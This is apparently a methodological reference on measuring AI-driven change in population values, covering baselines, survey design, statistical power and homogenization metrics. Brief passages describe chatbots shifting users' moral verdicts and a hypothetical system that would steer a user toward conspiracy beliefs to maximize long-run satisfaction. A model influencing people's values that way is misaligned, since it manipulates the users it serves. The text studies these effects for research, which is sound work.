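Researchers still need the estimate, because comparing only with the starting point can hide an effect entirely. If tolerance had stayed at 4.00 when it was expected to reach 4.25, that comparison would show no change, even though something had held tolerance back. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar danger for individuals, which they call lock-in. A therapy chatbot that served only the wishes a user had on the first day might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come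 to question.

On the third baseline, the country has moved closer to the 4.60 that people would endorse on reflection. Researchers can't survey people's reflective views directly, but deliberative polling offers a rough substitute. J-PAL, a research centre known for field experiments on poverty, describes it as an attempt to gauge what people would think if they knew more about the issues. A random sample of citizens talks in small groups and with policy experts. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report on a deliberative poll in the United States in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* More than 500 registered voters discussed five major issues over a long weekend, and a control group answered the same questions. Because the issues were political, the poll measured attitudes rather than general values.

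A weekend of discussion is also only one way to reflect. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* names circularity, indeterminacy and passivity as problems for the view that people should value whatever an idealized version of themselves would value. People have to use their present values to decide what counts as ideal, and different ideals may lead the same person to different conclusions. Van de Poel gives an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie, in which members of a group revise their desires out of concern for one another. If one member is an egoist who never adjusts, everyone else may end up wanting whatever the egoist wants.

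### Users adopt a chatbot's moral verdicts

In the second case, the share of users who call an act wrong has risen by 15 percentage points since the start, 13 more than researchers would have expected without the chatbot. The size of this apparent effect depends on what "without the chatbot" means. Some users would have asked a friend or a priest, others would have searched the web, and many would have asked nobody.

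Carroll and colleagues compare an AI system with one that does nothing, which they admit is hard to define in practice. Rahman and colleagues instead used a control group that read AI-written text, so the shift they report is the effect of chatting with an AI beyond that of reading its text. We can't tell from this how either compares with using no AI. The control group also drifted slightly toward personal interests during the session, so the researchers subtracted its change from the change in the chatbot groups.

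Measured against the reflection baseline, users as a group have moved closer to their considered view. They started 10 points below the share who would condemn the act on reflection and are now 5 points above it. But many may have changed their minds by taking the chatbot's word for it. The totals also can't show whether the people who changed their minds are the same ones who would have done so after careful thought.

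### A minority view disappears from public writing

In the third case, the share of articles expressing the minority view has fallen from 10% to 4%, when it was expected to fall only to 9%. People may have abandoned the view, they may still hold it but no longer write about it, or writing assistants may have edited it out of their drafts. Counting articles cannot distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would also need to ask people privately whether they hold the view.

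Surveys should also measure what people think others believe. Van de Poel describes pluralistic ignorance, a term he takes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people follow a norm they privately reject because each thinks everyone else supports it. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, surveys find low support for female genital cutting although the practice is widespread. A minority view could fade from public discussion in a similar way if people who hold it see it less often, conclude that hardly anyone shares it, and keep quiet. Private support might stay at 10% for years while the public record suggests that it has collapsed.

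Asking what people would endorse on reflection gives no obvious target figure here. Most people might decide after careful thought that the view is false and still want its supporters to be able to publish it. They would endorse a healthy public debate, which doesn't correspond to a particular percentage of articles.

The expected course without AI is the best of the three baselines for measuring change, and the word "baseline" on its own is best reserved for it. Every report should also give the starting point, because it is the only one of the three that can be observed directly rather than estimated. The reflection baseline is more useful for judging a change than for measuring it.

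### Legitimate and illegitimate change

A shift in values caused by AI isn't necessarily bad. Van de Poel cites researchers who credit laptops with making children in Ethiopia more supportive of gender equality, a change many people would welcome. Some philosophers therefore judge a change by how it came about.

Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable. Her essay series, *The Value Change Problem*, concludes that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. She illustrates the difference with people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Both end up with the same taste, so anything wrong with Elsa's change must lie in how it happened. Ammann proposes that a change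 is more legitimate the more people direct it themselves and the more easily they can slow, stop or redirect it.

A third person, Finley, watches jazz videos chosen by a recommender system and becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. Finley didn't set out to love jazz, but nobody forced the videos on them either, and Ammann thinks the case has elements of both earlier cases. Most influence from AI is probably more like this than like a cult.

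Ammann offers her criterion as a starting point. It has the awkward consequence of counting against pressing a button that would instantly make everyone peaceful, and it needs more work for children, who direct little of their own upbringing. It is also hard to apply to populations, because a small shift in an average may combine many people like Daniel with a few like Elsa. A researcher would have to report how common each process was instead of calling the whole shift legitimate or illegitimate.

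Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test that doesn't depend on process. A system passes if the person would rate its effects at least as highly as those of a system that did nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to have. In their example, an AI system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea now but would be glad of the change afterward, so a system that simply maximized his satisfaction over a long enough period would convert him. Under the stricter test, it must leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a test this cautious often permits only inaction. Applied to a whole population, it would rule out almost any change, since somebody would nearly always object.

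### Can anyone measure a change without judging it?

Van de Poel separates describing a value change from judging it. We could judge the change to be progress, regress or morally neutral, or decide that nobody yet knows enough to judge it. Withholding judgment will often be right for new technologies, because people lack experience of living with them.

Bob's case supports this separation. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can look benign when it describes a different story. If the conspiracy videos were piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, many people would approve of the influence. The numbers describing the change would be identical, so we cannot tell from them whether it was good. Similarly, people who disagree about whether more tolerance is good can agree that it rose by 0.30 points.

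A researcher who measures tolerance and independence but leaves out loyalty and piety has already decided which changes deserve attention, and critics can object to that choice. Labels also carry judgments. For example, "personal focus", the term Rahman and colleagues use, sounds worse to some people than "independence" would, although their measure includes openness to change as well as ambition.

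Even the scoring method can change the apparent result. To find each person's priorities, Rahman and colleagues subtracted the person's average rating across all the values from their rating of each value. On these adjusted scores, concern for others fell after a chatbot conversation. The unadjusted ratings of concern for others hardly changed, while people's average rating of all the values rose. Both calculations are correct, but a headline saying that chatbots make people care less about others would be wrong.

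The meaning of a question can also change while its wording stays the same. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that moral concepts shape the effects of new technology, and uses "brain death" as an example. A survey question about when a patient has died would not have meant quite the same thing before ventilators could keep a body functioning after the brain had stopped. If chatbots change what people understand by "friend", the meaning of a question about the value of friendship may change too.

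No choice of indicators is neutral, but choosing to measure tolerance doesn't determine whether it will rise or fall. Researchers can reduce the bias by asking people with opposing views to nominate indicators. Changes that those people leave out will still go unnoticed, so researchers should publish the list.

### A rule for recording the result

A workable rule is to record the direction, size and process of a change separately, then judge the change against a stated standard. A record for the invented chatbot users might look like this.

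| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direction | More users call the act wrong |
| Size | Up from 40% to 55%, which is 13 points above the baseline (plausible range 8 to 18) |
| Process | Most users asked for a verdict, and few asked for reasons or for the opposing case |
| Standard | Users should direct the change and be able to reverse it |
| Verdict under that standard | Doubtful |

Someone with another standard can keep the first three entries and replace the last two. Someone who cares only whether the users reached the right answer might call the result an improvement. Sharma and colleagues would ask whether the new judgments are authentic to the users' own values, and don't regard deferring to someone else as a problem in itself.

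The process entry will often have the weakest evidence. Surveys can show how far an average moved, but finding out how the change happened takes chat logs, experiments or interviews. Without those, the entry should be "unknown".

Recording the direction and size of a change separately from the verdict on it also lets later readers reconsider the verdict. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) observe that moral beliefs have changed before and will probably change again, and outline eight ways people today might respond. Readers in 2060 who no longer shared the standard behind a 2026 verdict of "harmful" would have little use for the verdict alone, but they could still use the recorded direction and size.

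### Why register the plan in advance

Researchers can preregister a study by depositing a dated plan before they see the data. For value change, the plan should name the indicators, the population, the measurement dates, the method of estimating the baseline and the size of change that would trigger an entry in a register. It should also state the standard for judging the result, because people may otherwise choose one that suits what they found.

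The main reason to choose the change in advance is that a large survey offers many chances to find one by accident. Suppose researchers test 19 values for a change in the average and a change in the spread, which makes 38 tests. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about two false alarms. The chance of at least one is 86% if the tests are independent. A team that searches the results and publishes only the most striking one will therefore usually have a change to report, even when none has occurred.

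Teng and colleagues also asked people how severely to punish the wrongdoers, and the results depended on the measure and the date. On a combined index, the chatbot had a modest effect right after the conversation and no detectable effect two weeks later. But the people it had pushed toward strictness wanted harsher punishment only at two weeks. A researcher who chose the measure and date after seeing the results could therefore report a temporary effect, a delayed effect or no effect. Teng and colleagues report all of these and call the influence on punishment limited and inconsistent.

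Thresholds need to be registered for the same reason. If a company and its critics agree on a threshold beforehand, neither can convincingly change it after seeing the results. Without that agreement, if a survey finds a shift of 0.08 SD, the company may insist that only changes above 0.1 matter, while a critic may say that the limit was always 0.05. The threshold should be the same for a rise in tolerance as for a fall.

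A plan should also explain how to report a result that falls short of the threshold. Rahman and colleagues, who preregistered their experiment, give the smallest effect they could reliably have detected beside each null result. One of their measures treats each person's priorities as a direction on a circle of values. The spread of those directions narrowed by about 5 degrees, but the study could reliably detect only changes of about 23 degrees or more. Although they found that people did not converge on the same priorities, the study could have missed a fair amount of convergence.

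A registered plan may miss some changes, because nobody can list in advance every value that AI might affect. Researchers should be free to explore their data and report unexpected findings, provided they label them as such. They can then add the new indicator to the plan, with a date, and test it in the next round of the survey. Where data already exist, as with surveys that have run for decades, researchers can still commit to a plan for future rounds, though this won't remove the influence of results they have already seen.

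## Measuring values with repeated surveys

To measure change in a population's values, researchers must ask comparable groups of people the same questions over many years. Two surveys that do this began decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey (GSS) in the United States since 1972. The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and has since covered about 120 countries. Both have recorded large changes, but small drifts are much harder to detect.

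### Three ways to ask about obedience

World Values Survey (WVS) interviewers usually visit people at home. According to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*, a new round takes place about every five years and uses the same core questionnaire in every country. National samples are fairly small. The WVS documentation for the fifth round sets a minimum of 1,200 completed interviews in most countries.

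One WVS question asks people to pick up to five qualities that they consider especially important for children to learn at home, from a list that includes obedience, imagination, hard work and tolerance. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) reports that 50% of British adults picked obedience in 1998 and only 11% in 2022. In the United States, the share fell from 39% in 1990 to 21% in 2017. Other answers hardly changed. In the UK, 79% chose tolerance and respect for others in 1990, and 76% did in 2022.

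General Social Survey (GSS) interviewers ask Americans which one of five things matters most for a child to learn: to think for themselves, to work hard, to help others, to obey or to be popular. *What's the Most Important Thing Children Should Learn?* (2021) reports that the share choosing obedience fell from 23.4% in 1986 to 9.9% in 2018. The share choosing thinking for oneself also fell, from 51.2% to 41.6%, while the share choosing hard work rose from 11.2% to 27.6%.

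The two surveys give different figures for Americans at almost the same time, 21% and 9.9%, because picking obedience as one of five good qualities is easier than putting it first. Neither figure is the true share of Americans who value obedience. A result can only be compared with earlier results from the same question.

Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values appeared earlier, avoids asking about values by name. His questionnaires contain short portraits of people, such as somebody who thinks people should follow rules even when nobody is watching, or somebody who wants to be rich. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. Several portraits cover each value, so misreading one sentence distorts the results less than it would in the GSS question. Some people say that nearly every portrait resembles them, so researchers often subtract each person's average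 rating from their scores, as Rahman and colleagues did.

### New samples or the same people

The WVS and the main GSS are repeated cross-sections, which ask a new sample the same questions each time. If the average rating of obedience stays at 3.5 in two cross-sections, perhaps nobody changed, or perhaps half the country moved up and half moved down. A panel survey can distinguish these cases because it returns to the same people.

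Panels have their own errors. The people who drop out may differ from those who stay. If a quarter of a panel drops out, and those people were 0.2 SD less tolerant than the rest, the panel's average tolerance rises by 0.05 SD although no one has changed. Comparing the remaining people only with their own earlier answers removes this error. This doesn't help if the people who leave are also the ones whose values are changing, a possibility Vaisey and Kiley raise about their own data. A panel also contains no new young adults unless researchers add some, so it can miss a change that happens mostly among people who grew up with AI.

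A few surveys combine the two designs. Mark Boukes, who runs the Dutch part of the WVS, writes in *World Value Survey* that he has included some of the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026. Those people will have answered twice before ChatGPT appeared and once after.

### Age, period and cohort

The average can move because people change as they get older (an age effect), because everyone reacts to the same events (a period effect), or because one generation replaces another (a cohort effect). *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on research that found predictable shifts in values over a lifetime. Generational replacement may explain much larger changes. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a ban on interracial marriage, but three decades later so few did that the GSS dropped the question (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in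 Personal Culture Using Panel Data*). Kiley and Vaisey think generational turnover explains most changes of this kind better than persuasion does.

AI could change a population's values in two ways. If chatbots change the values of adults of all ages, that is a period effect. A cohort effect occurs if children who grow up with chatbots turn out differently, and it will take decades to reach the whole population. In the earlier example, a fifth of adults were replaced over fifteen years, or about 1.3% a year. If newcomers are 0.75 SD more tolerant than the people who die, replacement alone raises the average by about 0.01 SD a year.

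The three effects are hard to separate because a person's birth year plus their age gives the calendar year. Suppose everyone becomes 0.01 SD more tolerant each year because of AI. Researchers would see the same answers if AI had no effect, but people became 0.01 SD more tolerant with every year of age and each birth year started 0.01 SD above the one before. No sample is large enough to distinguish these explanations, and following the same people in a panel doesn't help because their ages rise in step with the calendar year.

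Researchers can look for a change in how fast a value is shifting. Aging and generational replacement were already affecting survey results before 2022, and neither is likely to have sped up suddenly that year. If tolerance rose steadily for thirty years and then began to rise twice as fast among people of every age, something new probably happened, although AI would be only one possible cause.

### Does the question still mean the same thing?

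Measurement invariance means that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers to a question on average, regardless of their group or the survey year. To test it, researchers need several questions about one value. They model each answer as a starting level, plus the strength of the person's value multiplied by a weight, plus noise. If the weights are the same in two survey years, a given difference in the value produces the same difference in answers, on average, in both years. Researchers can compare averages between the years only if the starting levels also match.

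A survey might measure tolerance with three questions, one of which asks whether people should be free to live with any partner they choose. By 2035, some respondents may take "partner" to include a chatbot. If this lowers the average answer to that question by 0.3 points, the three-question average falls by 0.1 points, and the country looks less tolerant even though its tolerance hasn't changed. A researcher could notice that answers to one question had shifted relative to the other two. The GSS question on what children should learn has no companion questions, so researchers can't check it this way.

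Changing the answer options can do similar damage. King's College London notes that the WVS list of children's qualities had ten items instead of eleven in the fourth and fifth rounds, and that "good manners" was missing in the sixth. In 2022, 85% of people in the UK picked good manners. Without that option, most people can pick another quality instead, which may raise the figures for the other qualities.

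How people take a survey can also affect the results. NORC keeps the wording of old GSS questions fixed so that changes in the results reflect changes in opinion. But in 2021 the pandemic forced it to replace most face-to-face interviews with a web questionnaire, and since 2022 it has used both. The measured share of Americans who put obedience first fell from 9.9% in 2018 to 5.8% in 2021, or about 1.4 points a year, more than three times the pace of the previous 32 years. Some of that fall may be real, but people may also answer an interviewer differently from a web questionnaire. NORC's *What is New About the 2024 GSS Release 3* warns researchers to take extra care not to mistake effects of the new methods for changes in opinion since 2021.

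When a values survey changes a question's wording, the best protection is to randomly assign half the respondents to the old wording and half to the new. Any difference between the halves beyond chance then comes from the wording, and researchers can subtract it from the trend. Pew Research Center (2026) randomly assigned the members of its American panel to one of two forms of a questionnaire on AI.

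### Forty years of countries growing apart

WVS data from 1981 to 2022, covering 406,185 people in 76 national cultures, suggest that values in different countries grew further apart. People who worry that AI will make everyone think alike often assume that values were already converging. The analysis uses 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds. For each question and round, it calculates the standard deviation of the countries' average answers, with a larger number meaning that countries differ more.

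Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on those about tolerance and individual freedom. The spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In the first WVS surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose obedience as an important quality for children. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. Much of the divergence comes from rich Western countries, which moved toward individual freedom while many others stayed where they were. Neighboring countries became more alike, and within countries there was no general trend toward agreement or disagreement.

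Anyone who claims that AI is homogenizing values needs to compare the survey results with a baseline in which countries' values continue to diverge. If the spread between countries stays flat until 2035, something may have held back that divergence.

Most of the divergence took place in the first five rounds, and the spread has roughly leveled off since then. A straight line through all the data since 1981 would therefore predict more divergence than a line through the last three rounds. Measured against the first baseline, a flat result would look like convergence, which a careless researcher might attribute to AI, even though it is about what the second baseline predicts. The second baseline is safer because the leveling off began years before ChatGPT, although three rounds are not much to base a forecast on.

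The first comparable data from the chatbot era are only now arriving. The eighth round of the *World Values Survey* runs from 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies, and the UK team is due to conduct its part in 2026, according to the Policy Institute at King's. Fieldwork for the related European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began in its first country in December 2025. One new round can show a jump from earlier results, but establishing a trend will take more rounds.

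### Do adults change for good?

Suppose that in three surveys held two years apart, a woman rates the importance of obedience 3, then 5, then 3, while a man rates it 3, 5 and 5. She seems to have changed her mind temporarily or ticked the wrong box, while his change may have lasted. Either pattern could arise by chance, so two people are too few to draw conclusions from, but the patterns become informative with a thousand people.

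If people's answers vary around fixed dispositions, the first and third surveys should correlate as strongly as the first and second, for example at 0.6 for every pair. If changes last and accumulate, the correlation should fall as surveys get further apart, so a correlation of 0.6 between neighboring surveys would mean about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) between the first and third. Kiley and Vaisey based their original test on this difference. They predicted people's third answer from the first two and checked whether the second answer was a better predictor than the first. For about 40% of 183 GSS questions it was no better, and for most of the others it was only slightly better.

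Vaisey and Kiley refined the test in 2021. They used the same questions in three GSS panels. The GSS interviewed each panel three times over four years, and together the panels ran from 2006 to 2014. Seven questions were missing from one or two of the panels, which left 536 sets of data.

Nine numbers summarize each set: the average answer in each of the three surveys, the variance in each, and the covariance of each pair. Vaisey and Kiley tried to reproduce these numbers with six simpler models. The models differ in whether each person has a fixed disposition, whether one answer carries over to the next, and whether the average can change between surveys. Two models have dispositions but no carry-over, and represent settled dispositions. The other four have carry-over and represent active updating, in which people make lasting changes. Two of these four also allow for fixed differences between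 people, because someone who always misreads a question in the same way would otherwise distort the result.

They scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity. They then compared the best settled model with the best updating model, and called the result inconclusive if the scores were less than two points apart. The comparison favored the settled model in 71% of the data sets and the updating model in 16%, and was inconclusive in the remaining 13%.

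Of the questions that appeared in all three panels, 69 favored settled dispositions every time. Only three, about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home, favored active updating every time. The gun result is reassuring, because a gun bought one year is usually still in the house the next. Questions about civil liberties, which come close to measuring tolerance as a value, favored settled dispositions in 86% of cases.

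This is weaker evidence against AI shifting adults' values than it looks, because the test can miss a lasting drift that everyone shares. If every adult became more tolerant by the same small amount, their order from least to most tolerant would stay the same. The shift would appear in the models as a moving average, which one of the settled models allows, so the values could still be classed as "settled". Vaisey and Kiley also tried a stricter model in which the average could not move, and it fitted 83.4% of the data sets acceptably. But a drift of 0.01 SD a year would add up to only 0.04 SD over four years, which is easy to miss.

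Four years may also be too short. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) analyzed 428 measures from six longer-running panels in five countries, some lasting decades. He modeled each person's responses as a straight line that could slope up or down over the years. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, this model of lasting change fitted 297 measures best, a model of settled dispositions fitted 112 best, and the rest were unclear.

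Much of the disagreement between the two results comes from asking whether people change instead of how much. The people in Lersch's study changed by only about 0.07 SD on average over ten years. Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, measured the amount of change for 609 questions from seven panels. Leaving out random fluctuation, they calculated how much of the remaining variation came from people changing during the panel rather than from differences that existed when it began. The median share was 9.4% and the highest was 26%. Views on gender roles and civil liberties were near the bottom. Confidence in particular political leaders was near the top, which makes sense because the leaders themselves change.

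Most adults probably do change, but only a little, and even major life events may have little effect. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) examined 40 measures of political beliefs in Germany, Switzerland and the UK, and found no substantive effect from marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment or retirement. If losing a job doesn't shift someone's politics, it is fair to doubt that a chatbot will. However, people can discuss politics with a chatbot every evening, which may influence their views more directly than a life event does. The measures also mostly cover attitudes, not general values.

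Young people are the most likely to show an effect. Kiley and Vaisey found somewhat more lasting change among younger adults, and Edelmann and colleagues found more among Americans without a college degree than among graduates. A survey designed to detect AI's influence should include extra people from both groups.

### How large does a change have to be?

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a survey of a given size would probably find. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

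The calculation starts with the sample size. Surveys rarely draw people completely at random. Interviewers often visit several homes in one neighborhood, where people tend to resemble each other, and analysts give extra weight to underrepresented groups. The design effect measures how much these practices reduce the information in a sample. With a realistic design effect of 1.5, 1,200 interviews provide only as much information as 800 from a simple random sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults, had a design effect of 1.68, so its effective sample size was about 790.

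For two separate samples, the standard error of the change, measured in SDs, is the square root of 2 × design effect ÷ sample size. With 1,200 people and a design effect of 1.5, this is √(3 ÷ 1,200), or 0.05. Multiplying by 2.8 gives the minimum detectable change, 0.14 SD. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of success.)

A panel can detect smaller changes because each person is compared with their own earlier answers. If answers in the two surveys correlate at 0.7, the quantity under the square root falls to 30% of its former size, and the minimum detectable change for 1,200 people is 0.08 SD. Matching that with new samples would take 4,000 people in each survey, which is the target for the 2026 GSS, according to a grant summary on HigherGov.

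The last column of the table shows how long a steady drift of 0.01 SD a year would have to continue before each design would probably detect it. That rate is a guess, and a fairly high one given Lersch's figure of 0.07 SD in ten years.

| Design | Minimum detectable change | Years at 0.01 SD a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples of 1,200 | 0.14 SD | 14 |
| Two samples of 4,000 | 0.08 SD | 8 |
| Two samples of 10,000 | 0.05 SD | 5 |
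| Panel of 1,200, correlation 0.7 | 0.08 SD | 8 |
| Panel of 10,000, correlation 0.7 | 0.03 SD | 3 |

Detecting the drift with typical national WVS samples would take about three rounds, or fourteen years. Eleven annual samples of 1,200 would probably shorten that to ten years, as long as nothing else made values fluctuate from year to year.

The panel figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume a correlation of 0.7, which is at the high end for a single question. For most of the questions that Edelmann and colleagues studied, stable differences between people accounted for 55% to 70% of the variation in answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the panel of 1,200 could detect a change of 0.10 SD or more. Averaging several questions about the same value would raise the correlation.

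Detecting a change in how fast values are moving is harder than detecting a change in the values themselves. Suppose researchers have three equally spaced surveys of 1,200 people, two from before ChatGPT and one from after, and want to know whether values moved more in the second interval than in the first. Each survey's average has its own error, and the middle one's error counts twice because both intervals use it. The minimum detectable difference rises to 0.24 SD. Many claims about AI will depend on this kind of comparison, since values were already moving before ChatGPT.

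Spread is also hard to measure. If answers follow a bell curve, two samples of 1,200 could detect a fall of about 10% in the standard deviation, and two samples of 10,000 could detect a fall of about 3.5%. Samples of 1,200 would probably miss the 5% shrinkage in this reference's opening example. The next section covers other measures of variety, including ones for written text.

A null result from a small survey is therefore weak evidence that values haven't changed. The previous section described a shift of 0.2 SD among the tenth of adults who use companion chatbots, which moves the national average by 0.02 SD. Detecting the change in the national average would take nearly 59,000 people per survey. If each survey recorded who used companion chatbots, about 590 users per survey would be enough to detect the shift among them, but a sample of 1,200 people would contain only 120 users.

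### What the surveys about AI leave out

Several organizations now survey people about AI regularly, but most of their questions are about AI itself rather than people's values. *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* (Jackson) describes an international survey, repeated every two months, of how widely people use AI, how much they trust it and what they expect from it. When asked whom they trusted to act in their interest, people ranked chatbots second, behind their family doctor and ahead of faith leaders and elected representatives. This suggests that chatbots could influence people's values, but doesn't show whether they do.

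The USC Neely Center has tracked Americans' use of AI and their good and bad experiences with it since autumn 2023. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 Americans about AI in February 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its survey in June and July and breaks down the answers by how much people use AI. The Annenberg survey comes closer to what is needed, but it reports attitudes toward AI rather than people's broader values.

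Value surveys have the opposite gap, since they measure values but not AI use. The GSS has asked about obedience for decades, and in 2024 it included a question about AI replacing human work, but the answers don't show whether someone talks to a chatbot every night. The cheapest improvement would be adding a few questions about AI use to surveys that already measure values, or a few value questions to the AI trackers. The Neely Center's survey would be a good candidate because it draws on a long-running panel.

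Such a link would let researchers see whether the values of heavy users and non-users are drifting apart, and whether the gap depends on what people use AI for. It still wouldn't show that AI was responsible, since people who choose to use it heavily may have been changing anyway, a problem covered in a later section. Researchers would also still need large samples. In a panel of 1,200 split evenly between users and non-users, with the same correlation and design effect as before, the gap would have to grow by 0.15 SD before the survey would be likely to detect it. With 10,000 people, the gap would have to grow by only 0.05 SD.

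Repeated surveys could start with the questions Teng and colleagues asked in addition to running their chatbot experiment. They asked people how many times a week they used AI, how many months they had used it, and whether they used it for practical help, entertainment, company or escape. They also measured emotional and practical dependence separately. The reason for use probably matters more for value change than the number of sessions. For example, someone who asks for help with spreadsheets forty times a week may be less exposed than someone who asks twice a week how to behave toward their mother.

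Respondents can also interpret questions about AI use differently than researchers intend. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho report on interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK. Most took "AI" to mean chatbots and left out tools such as search, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Respondents would probably not report using recommender systems if a survey asked only about "AI", so researchers need to name the apps. Gallup also found that the answer "daily" combined people who use AI once a day with people who use it many times a day, and the two groups felt quite differently about it. It therefore split the category for its 2026 poll in more than 140 countries.

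### Answers written by AI

AI could also distort the surveys themselves. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes online surveys while posing as a person with a chosen background. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. He estimated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Those polls were very close, so the estimate applies more to elections than to values, but slow drift in values also produces small changes, which a modest number of fake responses could imitate.

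Real people use AI to answer surveys as well. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants recruited on an online research platform had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. AI-generated answers were more alike and more positive than answers people wrote before ChatGPT, especially about social groups. People on the platform take many surveys for pay, so the share using AI is probably much lower among people who talk to a WVS interviewer at home.

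Suppose AI produces none of the answers in a first survey and 10% of those in a second. If the AI answers are on average 0.5 SD more tolerant than the human ones, the measured average rises by 0.05 SD, as much as five years of the drift assumed above. If the AI answers all equal the human average instead, the measured average does not change, but the SD falls by 5%. Researchers might then conclude that AI had made people's values more similar, even though those values had not changed.

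Attention checks no longer offer much protection against AI-generated answers, so it is safer to control who takes part. Open websites that pay volunteers are easy targets for bots, but a bot can't simply sign up when researchers draw names or addresses at random and send invitations. An invited person could still hand the questionnaire to a chatbot, but has little reason to when the task is ticking boxes. Written answers are more vulnerable, so researchers can record whether text was typed or pasted and ask people afterwards whether they had help, making clear that they will be paid either way.

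In-person interviews are the strongest safeguard against AI-written answers, but also the most expensive. A survey that has moved online can keep a smaller face-to-face sample as a check. If the online answers grow more alike over the years and the face-to-face answers don't, AI-written answers are a likely explanation. However, if the face-to-face sample is too small, researchers could miss the difference. With 10,000 people online and 1,200 interviewed at home, they could expect to detect a difference in spread only if it reached about 7%.

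## Measuring whether expressed opinions are becoming more alike

AI-written answers can make a survey population look more uniform than it is. The same problem affects everyday posts, essays and messages, which researchers often study because they are plentiful and go back years. People discussing this research tend to mix up three claims: that language models produce similar outputs, that people who write with AI produce similar texts, and that people are coming to hold similar views. Only the third would be a change in the population's values or attitudes, and it has the least evidence.

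### How an average hides homogenization

Suppose a survey asks people how important obedience is in children, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first year, 20% of people give each answer. Ten years later, the shares are 5%, 25%, 40%, 25% and 5%. The average is 3 both times, but the share of people answering 1 or 5 has fallen from 40% to 10%.

The variance, the square of the SD, does reflect the change. In the first year it is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2.0. Ten years later it is 0.05 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.9.

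Entropy measures how evenly people are spread across the possible answers. It is the sum of each share multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the minus sign dropped. This gives 1.61 in the first year and 1.36 ten years later. The exponential of entropy is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of positions, which is the number of equally common answers that would produce the same entropy. Here it falls from 5 to about 3.9.

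| Shares giving answers 1 to 5 | Mean | Variance | Effective number of positions | Chance that two random people give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 3 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 5 / 25 / 40 / 25 / 5 | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 29% |
| 50 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 50 | 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% |

The last row shows why researchers need both measures. If the country splits into two opposed camps, the variance doubles because people are further apart, but the effective number of positions falls to 2 because three of the five answers have disappeared. The effective number would also be 2 if the camps had settled on neighboring answers, because entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are. It is safest to publish the share of people who gave each answer, so that readers can calculate either measure.

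### Turning text into numbers

Most writing does not come with a rating from 1 to 5, so researchers often convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) used lists of 3,072 numbers.

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two embeddings. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). For the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.6. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score much lower. The average score over all pairs of texts measures how alike a collection is.

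The average similarity between texts reflects their subject, vocabulary and tone as well as the opinions they express. "Immigration should rise" and "immigration should fall" share a subject and most of their words, so they may score as similar even though they disagree. The average can also stay the same while opinion splits into camps, because greater similarity within each camp can offset the growing distance between them.

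Topic entropy applies the entropy formula to the share of texts on each topic. It shows whether people are writing about fewer topics, but not whether they agree about them. It also treats every pair of topics as equally different, so a shift from Christianity to Islam counts as much as a shift from Christianity to motorcycles.

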